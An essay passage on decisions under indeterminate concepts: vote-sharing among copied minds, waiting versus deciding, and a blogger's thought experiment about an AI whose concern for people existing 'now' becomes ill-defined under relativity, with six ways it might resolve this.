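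Sharing one vote looks fair on the first day, when all the copies think alike. After thirty years, they will have different jobs, families and opinions, and a thousandth of a vote each will seem unjust. The town could give each copy a full vote after eighteen years, but someone could then win an election by making enough copies eighteen years in advance. The town would also need a rule for two voters who merged their minds, since the merged mind might deserve one vote or two.

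### Leaving the question open

Sometimes an agent can wait. The one with 1,000 units of carbon could make a little cubic diamond and keep the rest until people have decided about lonsdaleite. Waiting is most useful in ordinary uncertainty, because evidence may turn up. When the answer is indeterminate, there is no such evidence to wait for, though people may develop an acceptable convention, as they did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". That can take decades. Nora has five years, and if she never decides, the result will be the same as if she had declined.

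The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *Ontological Crises* (2018), describes a case he wouldn't know how to resolve. A programmer who thinks in terms of Newton's physics builds a powerful AI that cares only about people who exist now. The AI accepts corrections to its ethics only from him, and he dies. People from Earth have by then started to settle other galaxies, and the AI uses relativity, so which people exist "now" in a distant galaxy depends on how the AI is moving. For a galaxy a hundred million light-years away, the Earth's rotation is enough to shift "now" by about 150 years in either direction, so people there could start and stop mattering to the AI every day. Two instances of the AI moving at different speeds could place "now" centuries apart, and so disagree about whether to care about someone without disagreeing about any fact.

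McCluskey considers six things the AI might do. It could define the present by its own state of motion, or by a standard one for everybody. It could care only about people whose births it could already have observed, or about everyone except those whose births it could still affect. It could decide that when people live doesn't matter morally. Or it could guess what the programmer would have chosen if he had given up his original view. McCluskey would prefer this option if the programmer would have given up that view, but he stipulates that the programmer would reasonably have kept thinking another option served some of his goals better. All six seem somewhat counterintuitive to McCluskey. When he thinks in Newton's terms again, dividing people into those who exist now and those who don't still seems reasonable to him.
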